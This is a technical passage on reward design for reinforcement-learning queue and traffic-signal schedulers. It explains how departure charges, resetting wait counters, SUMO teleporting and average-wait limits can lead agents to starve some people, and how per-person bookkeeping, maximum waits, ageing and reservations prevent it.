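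In a busy queue, the agent also has to choose between people. Let h be the charge per step of waiting and μ the service rate, as in the cμ rule. Someone the agent never serves costs h/θ in waiting and then p when they leave. Serving them at once avoids both costs and takes 1/μ steps of the server's time. The saving per step of service is therefore

μ(h/θ + p).

If the server always has someone else to serve, the agent should choose the person with the highest index.

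Atar, Giat and Shimkin (2010), in *The cµ/θ Rule for Many-Server Queues with Abandonment*, reach this index by balancing arrivals and departures. Suppose people of one type arrive at rate λ, q of them are waiting and z servers are working on them. In the long run, arrivals equal completed services plus departures:

λ = μz + θq.

The number of people waiting is therefore q = (λ − μz)/θ. The cost per step is (h + θp)q, because each waiting person costs h and has a chance θ of giving up, which adds p. Assigning one more server to this type lowers that cost by μ(h + θp)/θ, which is the same index. The rule is called cμ/θ, where c stands for h + θp. If p is 0 and everyone has the same θ, the rule ranks people in the same order as the older cμ rule.

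The best plan serves everyone in the highest-ranked type, then everyone in the next, until the servers run out. Atar and colleagues describe this as "effectively starving the lower service classes".

### Why an equal charge doesn't reverse the order

The table compares the cost of never serving a patient person (θ = 0.01) and an impatient one (θ = 0.1), with h = 1. If both take equally long to serve, the agent favours the one with the higher cost.

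| Departure charge p | Patient person | Impatient person | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 110 | 20 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 200 | 110 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,010 | 1.09 |

An equal charge adds the same amount to both costs, so the gap stays at 90 and the patient person always goes first. To reverse the order, the impatient person's charge must exceed the patient person's by more than 90. If service times differ, a large charge p makes the agent favour whoever is quicker to serve. Atar and colleagues note that with no waiting charge the index is μp, so patience no longer matters.

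There is a reasonable argument for this bias. An overloaded queue will lose some people whatever the agent does, and total waiting is lowest if the people lost are those who would leave soonest. But people may leave early because their need is urgent or because they are unable to wait.

The bias can also conflict with the designer's own priorities. In *Dynamic Scheduling of a Multiclass Queue in the Halfin-Whitt Regime*, Ata and Kaşıkaralar (2025) estimated patience from about four million calls to a US bank. They valued an hour of waiting at $26 for a Premier customer and $22 for a consumer-loan caller, and set a higher departure charge for Premier customers. But if nobody answered, Premier customers hung up after about 6 minutes on average, and loan callers after 12. Premier customers therefore had a priority index of 63, against 96 for loan callers, so loan callers went first. If Premier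 customers had been as patient as loan callers, their index would have been 99 and they would have gone first.

### When the rule works

Atar and colleagues prove that the rule comes close to the lowest possible long-run average cost when there are many identical servers and more work than they can handle. The proof assumes random arrivals, a waiting charge that doesn't grow, and a chance of leaving that doesn't change with the time waited. The rule is easy to apply because it doesn't need the arrival rates. But Atar and colleagues mention an example in which it isn't near-optimal over a limited period, and they leave open how well it does when the servers can keep up.

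Ata and Kaşıkaralar tested the cμ/θ rule with and without overload. In their simulation of the bank, calls exceeded capacity only between 7 and 9 in the morning, but those two hours accounted for 76% of the cost. The rule performed notably better than the other simple policies they tried. They then set staffing so that the load was 95% all day, and changed the lower-ranked types while keeping every type's index the same. They made one group more patient and lowered its waiting cost, and did the opposite for the group ranked below it. Reversing the order of these two groups lowered the total cost by 10%, and by 20% in a version with larger changes.

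A two-person queue helps explain why. Suppose a patient and an impatient caller, with the θ values from the table, each need 10 steps of service, and nobody else is waiting. Let h = 1 and p = 100. If the patient caller goes first, the impatient one has a 65% chance of leaving during those 10 steps, and the expected cost is 72. If the impatient caller goes first, the patient one has a 10% chance of leaving, and the expected cost is 19.

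The impatient caller should therefore go first, as they should for any equal p above about 5.5. In an overloaded queue, no equal p would have this effect. The small queue has time to serve both callers, so the best order depends on the penalty for a short delay, roughly h + θp per step, rather than the penalty for never being served. The same reward can therefore lead the agent to favour impatient people on a quiet day and neglect them on a busy one, so the designer has to test the agent at several loads.

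More generally, a fixed ranking may not be the best policy for many systems with several servers, as Arapostathis, Biswas and Pang (2015) point out in *Ergodic Control of Multi-Class M/M/N+M Queues in the Halfin–Whitt Regime*. They study large systems that run close to full capacity.

*Dynamic Scheduling of Multiclass Many-Server Queues with Abandonment* (Long, Shimkin and colleagues, 2020) extends the rule to cases where the chance of leaving depends on how long someone has waited. If people become less likely to leave as they wait, and each type's cost grows faster than its queue, the best priorities change over time. The new index divides the cost of one more waiting person by the chance of leaving at the current wait, adds p, and multiplies the result by μ. In the paper's simulations, the chance of leaving after a wait of w falls as 1/(w + 1), so a type's index rises with its wait. If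 people instead become more likely to leave, and the cost grows more slowly than the queue, a fixed ranking is best, though it can leave the lowest-ranked types without any service.

### Rewards for serving people

A reward for each person served creates a different bias: the agent serves patient people later because they will probably still be there. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 per person and can serve one person per step. If it serves the impatient caller first, the patient one is still there at the next step with a probability of 0.99, for an expected total of 1.99. If it serves the patient caller first, the expected total is 1.90.

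Segev (2022), in *Near-Optimal Adaptive Policies for Serving Stochastically Departing Customers*, studies this problem for any number of customers, all present at the start, each with their own reward and chance of leaving. Solving it exactly requires considering every possible set of remaining customers, and the number of sets doubles with each additional customer. An earlier method by Cygan and colleagues guaranteed at least 70.9% of the best expected reward. Segev's method can get as close to the best expected reward as the designer wants, but its computing time grows faster than any fixed power of the number of customers.

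To simplify the problem, Segev separates out "quitters", who will almost certainly leave within one step, and "stickers", who will almost certainly stay until very late. There is always a near-optimal policy that serves at most one quitter, at the first step, and leaves all the stickers until as late as possible.

Serving impatient people first does little harm when nobody else arrives, because the agent eventually serves the patient ones too. But if a new impatient person arrives at every step, the agent may never serve them. It earns a reward of 1 per step whomever it serves, so it loses nothing by keeping a patient person waiting indefinitely. If arrivals sometimes stop, the agent earns the most by keeping patient people waiting so that it has someone to serve during the gaps.

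*Admission Control of Quasi-Reversible Queueing Systems* (2025) uses a reward of this kind, in which the system earns nothing for customers who give up or are turned away. Charging p for each person who leaves unserved, with no waiting charge, creates almost the same incentive. Everyone either gets served or leaves unserved, so the two totals differ only by p times the number of arrivals, apart from people still waiting at the end. A designer who wants to protect both patient and impatient people therefore needs a waiting charge as well as a charge for leaving unserved.

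### A call centre that charges 125 for a lost caller

*Optimising Call Centre Operations using Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Karunarathne, 2025) uses both charges. It simulates an eight-hour day with two staff and two types of call. Calls of the first type arrive every 100 seconds on average, and the callers hang up after an average of 300 seconds if nobody answers. For the second type, the averages are 120 and 400 seconds. Even if each call goes to the faster person for its type, there is enough work for 2.6 people, so the centre is bound to lose many callers.

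The agent sends each new caller to one of two queues. It loses 1 point for each second a caller waits, 1 for each second a member of staff is idle, and 125 for each caller who hangs up or is sent to a full queue. Li and Karunarathne chose 125 because callers waited about 126 seconds on average when a random policy assigned them.

The program calculates the reward only when a new call arrives, about every 55 seconds, and includes charges for anything that happened since the previous call. The authors acknowledge that this makes the measured waiting and idle times approximate. Their results can still be used for a rough check of what the agent is charged for.

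| Average per day | Random policy | Value iteration | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callers lost | 207 | 185 | 163 |
| Total penalty | 98,900 | 84,742 | 76,892 |
| Charge for lost callers | 25,875 | 23,125 | 20,375 |
| Charge for idle staff | 7,849 | 3,600 | 2,032 |
| Remaining penalty | 65,176 | 58,017 | 54,485 |
| Average wait × all callers | 67,183 | 60,306 | 51,842 |

Value iteration computes a policy from a simplified model of the call centre, and PPO is a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The last two rows agree to within about 5%, so the waiting charge works roughly like a running charge on every caller, including those who later hang up. The 125 is added to this charge.

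So is a caller with more than 125 seconds left to wait cheaper to lose? Yes. If the caller hangs up now, the charge is 125. If they are certain to stay, the rest of the wait costs more than that. In fact the limit is lower, because a caller who stays may still hang up later. For a caller with an average patience of 300 seconds who is d seconds from the front, the expected cost of staying is

(300 + 125)(1 − e^(−d/300)),

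which passes 125 at d = 105. For the more patient type, the limit is 109 seconds. A departure also shortens the wait for everyone behind, which lowers both limits further. Many callers probably had that long left to wait, since the average wait was 98 seconds even under the best policy.

This agent has little opportunity to exploit the low charge. It can't skip callers, because each queue runs in order of arrival and callers can't switch queues. The policy with the highest reward also lost the fewest callers, although the totals don't show whether one type hung up more often than the other. An agent that could choose which caller to answer next would have more opportunity to exploit the charge, so a designer should check the 125 before using it in such a system.

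### How to set the departure charge

One way to set the charge is to estimate what the service is worth to the person who misses it. Ata and Kaşıkaralar assumed that a call is worth as much as the time it takes. Each staff member handles about 12 calls an hour, so they divided the hourly cost of waiting by 12. For an ordinary customer, that gives $24 / 12 = $2, the cost of five minutes of waiting. They call this approach crude. A $2 charge would be far too low for someone calling to stop a fraudulent payment.

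The designer can then check whether the charge is large enough to change the agent's decisions. To make serving a lone person worthwhile however soon they might leave, p should be at least C, the one-time cost to everyone else. For someone the agent will serve in d steps, p should also exceed

(h/θ)(e^(θd) − 1).

The charge for a person who gives up should be at least the cost of the wait they had left. Otherwise the agent gains when they leave. For the less patient callers in the study by Li and Karunarathne, that cost is 515 for a remaining wait of 300 seconds and about 1,900 for one of 600 seconds.

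If the system is often overloaded, the designer also has to decide whether impatient people should rank lower. If not, each type i can have its own charge,

pᵢ = P − h/θᵢ,

where P is the same for everyone and larger than the highest h/θᵢ. Never serving someone then costs P, however patient they are. With P = 600, the charge would be 300 for the less patient callers in the call centre and 200 for the others. An equal charge is safer when the agent can't choose between people. In *Reinforcement Learning in MDPs with Information-Ordered Policies* (2025), for example, every job that misses its deadline incurs the same penalty, but the agent controls only the speed of the server.

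These formulas need an estimate of θ. Averaging only the waits of people who left would make people seem too impatient, because the most patient usually get served before they would have left. In the bank's data, only 2% of callers hung up, so Ata and Kaşıkaralar used a statistical method that also includes the callers who got through. If the chance of leaving is constant, a simple way to estimate θ is to divide the number of people who gave up by everyone's total waiting time. For the PPO policy, this gives 163 / 54,485, or an average patience of 334 seconds, between the true values of 300 and 400.

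A very high p can also cause starvation. When the queue is near capacity, each step of delay adds a penalty of about h + θp, so a large p makes the agent serve whoever is most likely to leave. With h = 1 and p = 1,000, the penalty per step is 101 for an impatient person and 11 for a patient one, however long the patient person has waited. Under the squared waiting penalty, a patient person who has waited w steps adds 2w + 1 + 10 per step, which exceeds the 101 for a new impatient arrival after 45 steps.

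### When leaving means going home untreated, or dying

In a hospital, θ can be the chance per hour that a waiting patient dies. The sickest patients then have the highest θ. Under a waiting charge alone, neglecting them lowers the reward least, because the charge stops when they die. A neglected patient with a 10% chance of dying each hour adds an expected 10 hours of waiting, while one with a 1% chance adds 100.

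Adding p only partly corrects this, because p sets how much waiting by others the agent will accept to prevent one departure. With h = 1 per minute and p = 500, the agent will accept one more death to save 500 minutes of waiting, or five minutes for each of 100 patients. A larger p raises the number of minutes, but any finite p still permits the trade.

Long and colleagues avoid the trade for the most critical patients in their simulated emergency department. Patients in the two most urgent of five levels always go first, so they need no departure charge in the model. The other three levels follow the index, with departure charges of 3, 2 and 1. The patients need about 134 treatment places, but the department has 100. The two urgent levels had almost no queue. The other three still received treatment because the urgent patients need only 50 of the places, but they would get none if the urgent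 patients needed all 100.

The right charge is harder to estimate for patients who go home untreated. *Factors Associated with Patients Leaving Without Being Seen* (Odorizzi, Blais-Amyot and colleagues, 2025) reports that patients left before seeing a doctor in 9.1% of 170,536 emergency visits at one Ottawa hospital. Most such patients have less urgent conditions, but *Reasons and Features of Patients Who Leave the Emergency Department* notes that some get worse and a few die. Mataloni, Colais and colleagues (2018), in *Patients who leave Emergency Department without being seen or during treatment*, say they are more likely to return than discharged patients, but the evidence on later hospital admissions and deaths is disputed.

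The charge for a patient who gives up waiting should include the expected cost of a return visit and of any harm in the meantime, estimated separately for each level of urgency. Since the evidence on harm is uncertain, the designer can train the agent once with a low estimate and once with a high one, then compare which patients it leaves waiting. If the two runs leave different patients waiting, clinicians should choose the value.

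## Keep counting people who drop out of the record

Someone can disappear from the record while still waiting, even if the reward penalizes long waits and people giving up. This can happen when a counter resets, a time window fills up, or a simulator removes a car that seems stuck. The penalty for that person then stops, so training pushes the agent towards actions that cause these disappearances.

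SUMO, the traffic simulator behind SUMO-RL, has several rules of this kind. The table applies them to a driver who waits 20 minutes (1,200 seconds). The defaults come from SUMO's list of options and SUMO-RL's *Sumo Environment* documentation.

| Event | SUMO's default | SUMO-RL's default | Recorded wait after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle moves | The current wait returns to 0 | Same | At most 120 s, if the queue moves up every two minutes |
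| The wait outlasts the memory | The accumulated wait covers the last 100 s | It covers the last 1,000 s | 100 s in SUMO, 1,000 s in SUMO-RL |
| The vehicle is stuck at the front of a queue | After 300 s, SUMO moves it to the next free road | It stays where it is | 300 s in SUMO |
| The road is too full to enter | The vehicle waits outside the network | Same, with an option to discard it | 0 s |

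### Counters that forget

SUMO has two waiting counters. SUMO's *Command 0xa4* defines the first as the time a vehicle has been standing without a break. The lone driver at the side road's stop line never moves, so this counter correctly reaches 1,200 if SUMO leaves the car there.

A driver further back in a queue moves up each time a car leaves, which restarts the driver's waiting counter. If that happens every two minutes, the counter never passes 120 seconds. Under a squared penalty based on this counter, a 20-minute wait adds 10 × 120² = 144,000 instead of 1,200² = 1,440,000. The agent can therefore cut its penalty by giving a road just enough green for one car, because that restarts the counters of everyone behind it. On the sumo-user mailing list, the SUMO developer Jakob Erdmann advised users to do their own bookkeeping when a vehicle waits through more than one cycle of the lights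 (*How to calculate the sojourn time of à vehicle on a lane*, 2022).

The second counter adds up standing time and doesn't restart when the vehicle moves, but it covers only a recent window. According to SUMO's *MSVehicle::WaitingTimeCollector Class Reference*, the program stores only the waiting intervals inside that window, so a designer can't recover older waiting times from this counter. In *Regarding vehicle delay in the virtual queues* (2022), a thread on the sumo-user mailing list, a user asked why the counter was sometimes lower than the total in SUMO's trip records, and Erdmann pointed to the 100-second window.

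The window can change which policy is best under the difference reward. In the original side-road example, serving the driver adds 36 steps to the main road's accumulated waits, or 180 seconds with five-second steps, so the agent serves the driver once their own wait outweighs that. With SUMO's window, the driver's wait never counts for more than 100 seconds, so the agent does best by never serving them.

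SUMO-RL's 1,000-second memory is long enough in this example, but not if the main road has about 65 drivers or more, because serving the side road then adds over 1,000 seconds of waiting. By default, a SUMO-RL run lasts 20,000 seconds and has no enforced maximum green time, so a driver could wait at the red light for the whole run, and the last 19,000 seconds would add nothing to the total. Setting the memory to at least the length of the run fixes this. Hugging Face's documented settings for the OpenEnv version don't include the memory, so its users may have to change the code.

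### Cars that SUMO moves on

If a vehicle waits at the front of a queue for more than 300 seconds, SUMO treats it as gridlocked and *teleports* it to the next free road on its route. According to SUMO's documentation, if there is no room, the vehicle goes into an invisible buffer outside the network. It travels along its route virtually until it finds a space or reaches the end, where SUMO removes it.

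A reward that counts only vehicles on the approach is the same whether a vehicle teleports or leaves on a green light. A running penalty of 1 per second stops at 300 instead of 1,200, and the difference reward rises as usual when the vehicle disappears, although the lights never changed. In the version of the example with spare capacity, serving the driver adds 120 person-steps, or 600 person-seconds, to the others' waiting time. With teleporting, the penalty for leaving the driver waiting is only 300, so even without discounting the agent gets more reward by letting SUMO teleport the vehicle.

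Real drivers behind that one could still wait a long time. SUMO would free one car from the queue about every five minutes. The fourth driver would therefore wait 20 minutes, but that driver's first counter would never go much above 300.

Teleporting clears gridlock, which is common in congested simulations. Some of it comes from flaws in how SUMO models lane changes. With teleporting off, as in SUMO-RL, one such flaw can block a lane for the rest of a run and penalize the agent for a jam it didn't cause. Some designers deliberately limit how long a vehicle can wait. *Topology-Assisted Spatio-Temporal Pattern Disentangling for Scalable MARL in Large-scale Autonomous Traffic Control* (2025) teleports vehicles that exceed a waiting threshold, and calculates average travel time only from vehicles that complete their trips.

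The number of teleports can differ greatly between controllers. *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight controllers on a simulated grid with 1,473 vehicles. In the scenario with the worst road closure, SUMO teleported an average of 117 vehicles per run under IDQN, which trains a separate agent for each junction. It teleported 42 under max-pressure control, 2 under the paper's new controller, and none under fixed-time lights. The results include teleported vehicles with their full travel times, but they probably still understate the delays that IDQN would have caused without teleporting, because SUMO freed those vehicles.

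### Drivers who can't enter the network

When a road is full, SUMO puts new vehicles in an insertion queue outside the network and keeps trying to add them. A driver who spends 20 minutes there isn't in any lane, so neither counter records the wait. SUMO's *time loss*, the extra travel time compared with an unobstructed trip, also starts only when the vehicle enters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) calculates its reward from time loss, so the reward leaves out any wait before entry.

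Suppose two roads each have room for 20 cars and both are full. Another 60 cars are waiting to enter the first road, and none are waiting to enter the second. If the agent lets 20 cars leave the second road, the number of queued cars on the roads falls by 20. If it lets 20 leave the first, 20 more take their place and the number stays the same. A queue-length reward therefore favours the second road, although four times as many cars are waiting on the first road or to enter it. Each car that enters also starts with a recorded wait of 0, even if it has already waited 20 minutes to get in.

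Discarding these vehicles would make the problem worse. With a limit of 600 seconds, SUMO would delete any vehicle that couldn't enter within that time, so an agent could permanently reduce its traffic by keeping an entry road blocked. SUMO-RL's default is −1, which means that SUMO never discards them, according to SUMO's own list. SUMO-RL's page describes this value as "no delay", which sounds as if vehicles are discarded immediately.

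Nguyen and colleagues simulated a road network from Ingolstadt with 4,240 scheduled vehicles and measured the effect of leaving these drivers out. Their controller, GNN-MPC, uses a neural network to predict how traffic will respond to different signal plans. They also tested max-pressure control with and without a count of the cars stopped further up each road.

| Controller | Vehicles that never entered | Average travel time of those that entered | Average for all scheduled vehicles |
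|---|---|---|---|
| Max-pressure | 193 | 227.0 s | 309.5 s |
| Max-pressure with upstream counts | 15 | 262.5 s | 268.2 s |
| GNN-MPC | 12 | 228.6 s | 232.8 s |

When only the vehicles that entered are timed, max-pressure control ties with GNN-MPC, and the upstream counts make it 35.5 seconds worse. They make it 41.3 seconds better when every scheduled vehicle is timed from its planned departure. Max-pressure control follows a fixed rule and hadn't learned to keep vehicles out, but an agent trained on the travel times of vehicles that entered would earn a higher reward for keeping others out.

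### Queues beyond the sensors

Real sensors leave people out in a similar way. In *Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks for Traffic Signal Control*, Ault and Sharon report that some earlier studies assumed sensors covering the whole road, while others assumed a range of 50 or 200 metres. Their own comparison uses 200 metres. At about 7.5 metres per stopped car, a 50-metre range covers six or seven cars in each lane.

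A longer range doesn't always help. Nguyen and colleagues also assumed 200 metres, but measured each lane only from the point where it begins. In Ingolstadt, many approaches widen into short turning lanes just before the lights, and the median lane is 24 metres long, enough for about three cars. Between 57% and 62% of the queued length was further back. A driver who waits 19 minutes there and one minute in the turning lane is recorded as waiting one minute. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a controller that minimizes only the measured queues may hold vehicles where no sensor counts them. When they retrained GNN-MPC without the upstream counts, 174 vehicles never entered the network and the average for all scheduled vehicles rose to 306 seconds.

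In a simulation, the designer can base the reward on every vehicle, including those beyond the sensors, while limiting the observation to what the real junction could measure. The agent may then learn that a lane that refills as fast as it empties usually has a long queue behind it. If that isn't enough, the junction needs a sensor further back. An agent that keeps training on the street would also need one, because its reward could include only the cars the sensors detect.

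### Waiting lists and hand-offs

A waiting list can leave people out if they aren't added when they start waiting. In May 2014, an interim report by the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs described this problem in the department's Phoenix health system. Investigators found 1,700 veterans who were waiting for a primary care appointment but weren't on the electronic waiting list, so their recorded waits hadn't started. In a sample of 226 patients, the average wait for a first appointment was 115 days, compared with 24 in the official data. Reported waits were a factor in managers' awards and pay rises.

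An agent that decides when to register people would have the same incentive. If its charge starts at registration, it can lower the charge by registering people late.

Transfers can also reset the recorded waiting time. If a caller waits 20 minutes but the agent moves them to a new queue every four minutes, and each queue starts its own counter, the squared penalty is 5 × 4² = 80 instead of 20² = 400. If the penalty stops when a case leaves the agent's own queue, a transfer ends it just as completing the service would, even if nobody ever answers the caller.

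Carrying the elapsed wait over to the new queue corrects the total wait, but the designer must still decide which agent to penalize. If only the current holder is penalized, each agent has a reason to hand off the people who have waited longest. The designer can avoid this by giving all the agents the same reward, as Crites and Barto did with their four lifts, or by penalizing the sender until an agent serves the person.

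### One entry per person

A separate program should keep one entry for each person, from their first request until they receive the service or the program records their departure. The reward should use these entries, whether or not the agent can observe the person. If person i first asked at time sᵢ, their elapsed wait at time t is

wᵢ = t − sᵢ,

and the squared running charge is the sum of 2wᵢ + 1 over all open entries. A 20-minute wait then costs 1,440,000, wherever the person waits and however often they move. The designer can still copy elapsed waits into the observation, but the agent's actions must not reset or delete an entry. In a road network, where part of the elapsed time is ordinary driving, the designer should subtract the time the trip would take without delays.

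SUMO's *Simulation Value Retrieval* lists the events that such a program needs, including each vehicle's entry into the network, teleports and arrival. The program should start each vehicle's record at its planned departure. The loading time would be too early, because SUMO loads vehicles in advance, and the time of entry into the network would be too late. The program should also keep its own clock, because SUMO returns an error value for a vehicle outside the network.

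Teleporting or discarding a vehicle doesn't count as serving its driver. The agent can no longer serve that driver, so the program should close their entry with a single charge of at least C, the cost to everyone else of serving them. The program should apply the departure charge when someone gives up, and keep the entry open when someone transfers.

The designer can check the entries at any time, because the number opened must equal the total served, departed, removed and still open. In the Ingolstadt runs with ordinary max-pressure control, an average of 3,753 vehicles finished within the measured period, 52 finished shortly afterwards, 242 were still on the road and 193 never entered, for a total of 4,240. SUMO's standard trip records would fail this check because they include only vehicles that have arrived, unless the designer turns on the two options that add unfinished and undeparted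 trips. In SUMO's summary output, "waiting" means waiting to enter the network, and cars stopped at a red light appear under "halting" (Erdmann, sumo-user mailing list, 2019).

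## Fix limits that the agent cannot trade away

Even a growing penalty doesn't set a maximum wait. Under the squared penalty, the side-road driver waits longer when the main road is busier, and waits 604 steps when 200 drivers are queuing there. If nobody should wait more than 120 steps whatever the traffic, the designer needs a rule that leaves the agent no choice but to let the driver go by then.

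A rule also covers situations the agent has rarely seen in training, such as a wait of 500 steps after a fault. It works poorly for ordinary waits because it doesn't account for how many people it delays. Most designers will therefore want a growing penalty for everyday decisions and a rule for extreme cases.

### A limit on the average protects nobody in particular

Some training methods accept a constraint, such as "maximize the reward while keeping the average wait under 10 minutes". Suppose 1,000 people use a service and 999 of them wait 5 minutes. The constraint holds as long as the last person waits no more than

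1,000 × 10 − 999 × 5 = 5,005 minutes,

or about three and a half days. A requirement that 99% of people wait less than 10 minutes holds too.

If the service never closes, the agent can leave some people waiting forever and still meet a limit on the average wait, even when the calculation includes people still in the queue. With one arrival per minute, a 10-minute limit allows an average of 10 people waiting, by Little's law. If ordinary traffic accounts for five of them, the other five can be people the agent never serves.

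*Cascade* (Adnan, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in a system that schedules requests to language models. The paper compares two policies for ordering requests, where each request has a target time for the first word of its answer. The policy that favoured short requests met 83.4% of the targets for short prompts, compared with 62.8% under the other policy, but 16.3% for very long prompts, compared with 34.2%. Short prompts are so common that a single overall figure hides this loss, so the paper reports each range of lengths separately. Separate constraints for each group would help in the same way, but the person who waits three and a half days could belong to any group, so the limit has to apply to each person's own wait.

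### A maximum wait

To enforce a maximum wait, the program checks everyone's elapsed wait before each decision. If nobody's wait has reached the trigger time, the agent chooses freely. Otherwise, the program blocks every action except serving the person who has waited longest.

Blocking actions in this way is called *action masking*. *Adaptive Transit Signal Priority Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning and Connected Vehicles* (Kwesiga, Guin and Hunter, 2024) uses it to limit how long each phase stays green at a simulated junction. The agent estimates a value for each of four phases and picks the phase with the highest. When the current phase reaches its maximum green time, the program replaces that phase's value with a large negative number, so the agent has to pick another. Each maximum is 1.25 times the green time the phase would need under fixed timings with the junction at 95% of capacity.

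The designer should limit how long anyone waits at each red light, because a maximum green time doesn't guarantee a maximum wait. Ending the main road's green gives the side road its turn if there are only two phases, but with four, the agent can alternate between two of them and never serve the others.

Even a maximum green time is off by default in SUMO-RL, and the designer has to turn it on with "enforce_max_green". According to the documentation, the value set for the maximum currently has no effect, so it is worth checking in a short run that the lights change.

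The trigger has to come earlier than the longest acceptable wait. If the server can't interrupt its current job, a person who reaches the trigger at step T still waits for that job and for everyone who reached the trigger before them. With k such people and at most s steps per job, the wait can reach

T + (k + 1)s.

For T = 60, s = 10 and k = 4, that is 110 steps.

In *Clairvoyant*, Sundaresan (2026) tested a trigger of this kind on a language model that answers one request at a time. The scheduler runs requests with short predicted answers first, but moves a request to the front once it has waited three times as long as a short request takes on average. In a test with 30 requests, 18.2% of the long ones waited past this trigger, which Sundaresan calls a hard bound on the delay, because a request moved to the front still had to wait until the server was free. The 99th percentile wait for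 long requests was 190 seconds, only slightly less than the 195 seconds when requests ran in order of arrival. The trigger still helped, because without it the longest wait exceeded 300 seconds.

### Priority that rises with age

Under *ageing*, priority rises gradually with the wait. For example, a learned agent can give each person a score between 0 and 100, and the program can then add 1 for every step they have waited. The person with the highest total goes next. Nobody can be overtaken by someone who arrived more than 100 steps after them, so only a limited number of people can overtake. This guarantee holds only if the agent's scores have a fixed range. It doesn't set a maximum wait, because a busy period can put many people ahead.

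Argonne National Laboratory in the United States uses an ageing rule called WFP on its supercomputers. Kurkure, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MARS*, give its formula. A job's priority is

(w / r)³ × n,

where w is its wait, r its requested running time and n the number of nodes (separate computers) it needs. Among jobs of equal size, a 100-hour job has to wait 100 hours to match a one-hour job that has waited one hour. The cube makes waiting count for more against size: doubling the wait makes up for needing an eighth as many nodes.

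Ageing can also work faster. The scheduler in *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) gives each request a score, runs the lowest-scoring request first, and multiplies a request's score by a constant below 1 for each interval it waits. If the constant is 0.5, a request that starts with 100 times the score of a new arrival overtakes it after 6.6 intervals.

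### Windows, reservations and the 170-day wait

A designer can also let the agent choose only from a window of the oldest requests. This limits how many requests it can neglect at once, but not how long it can neglect them. With a window of 50, the agent could ignore the same 49 requests forever and keep choosing whichever request enters the last place.

Some jobs also need more capacity than is ever free at one moment. Fan, Lan and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Agent for Scheduling in HPC*, studied this on Theta, an Argonne supercomputer with 4,360 nodes for users' jobs. Every job needs at least 128 nodes at once. They adapted Decima to Theta and found that it kept some large jobs, such as those needing 4,000 nodes, waiting for 170 days.

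The adapted Decima started only jobs that fitted on the nodes free at that moment, and it had no way to set nodes aside. Small jobs kept taking nodes as they came free, so 4,000 were seldom free together. The 170-day wait wasn't due to missing information, because Decima's input included how long each job had been queuing.

Fan and colleagues built a new scheduler, DRAS, that could. Its input gives each job's size, estimated running time, priority and time in the queue. For each node, it shows whether the node is free and, if not, how long until it should be. The reward on Theta is the average of three fractions:

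- the average wait of the selected jobs, divided by the longest wait in the queue
- the average size of the selected jobs, divided by the size of the machine
- the share of nodes in use

If one job has waited 170 days and the agent picks another that has waited one day, the waiting term adds only 0.002, compared with 0.333 for picking the oldest job. The old job therefore lowers the reward for every other choice until it runs. But the agent can never lose more than 0.333 this way, and the other terms can outweigh it. For example, starting a new 3,000-node job instead of the oldest 128-node job gains about 0.44 from the size and use terms together.

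DRAS schedules jobs in four steps:

1. The agent picks a job from the 50 at the front of the queue.
2. If enough nodes are free, the job starts and the agent picks again.
3. If not, the program reserves nodes for the job at the earliest time when enough will be free.
4. Until then, the agent fills the gaps with jobs that won't delay the reserved one. This is *backfilling*.

Suppose the agent picks a 4,000-node job when 3,000 nodes are free, another 1,000 will be free in six hours, and the rest are busy for longer. The job gets a reserved start time six hours away. Until then, the agent can start a four-hour job on some of the free nodes, but not an eight-hour one, because that would delay the reserved job. The reserved start time is reliable because users have to state a maximum running time, and the system kills any job that exceeds it. DRAS then refills the window with jobs that fit the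 gap, so large jobs at the front don't block backfilling.

Fan and colleagues trained DRAS on two months of Theta's records plus artificial jobs with similar patterns, and tested it on 21 later months.

| Scheduler | Reserves nodes | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival, with backfilling | Yes | 13 days |
| DRAS, policy-gradient version | Yes | 16 days |
| DRAS, Q-learning version | Yes | 20 days |
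| Largest job that fits | No | 95 days |
| Adapted Decima | No | 170 days |
| Random job that fits | No | 170 days |

Scheduling jobs in order of arrival gave the shortest maximum wait but a high average wait. Both versions of DRAS had a much lower average, mainly because jobs that started at once or filled gaps waited less. Jobs with reservations waited slightly longer than they did under order of arrival. In the policy-gradient version, reserved jobs were only 7.6% of all jobs but used 55% of the computing time.

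The results are good evidence for reservations, since scheduling jobs in order of arrival also avoided starvation, without any learning. An optimization method with the same objectives but no reservations had a maximum wait about twice that of DRAS. But DRAS's 16 and 20 days are test results, not guaranteed limits. The agent decides which job gets a reservation, and no rule requires it to choose the oldest. A designer who wants a guarantee should have the program make the reservation once a job has waited a set time.

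### Learned schedulers since DRAS

Kurkure and colleagues, who include two of the DRAS authors, recently retrained another learned scheduler, RLScheduler, on Theta's records from 2020 and tested it on those from 2021. It had the longest waits of the methods they compared, including one that chose at random among simple rules, and it did worst on large jobs.

Kurkure and colleagues' own scheduler, MARS, simulates possible schedules before each decision instead of training in advance. It can leave nodes idle to make room for a large job. When they set it to minimize average waits, small jobs on Theta waited 79% less on average than under WFP, and medium jobs 83% less. The largest jobs mostly did worse. MARS calculates its reward from the waits of jobs that start in the simulation, so a job that never starts adds no penalty. Any reward that counts a wait only when the job starts has this weakness,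 which may explain part of the result.

Much of the work on starvation limits in 2025 and 2026 concerns requests to language models. Answers vary widely in length, so running short ones first lowers the average wait but can starve long ones. In *Ranking Before Serving*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which answers would be short, and raised a request's priority after it had waited two minutes. Raising the priority slightly increased average latency but significantly reduced the 90th percentile, particularly under heavy load. *Multi-Layer Scheduling for MoE-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar trigger and recommends setting it below the 99th percentile of the normal time to the first word.

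A promotion can also be temporary. In *Chimera* (2026), the scheduler promotes a request after passing it over a set number of times in a row, then returns it to its normal priority after a set number of rounds.

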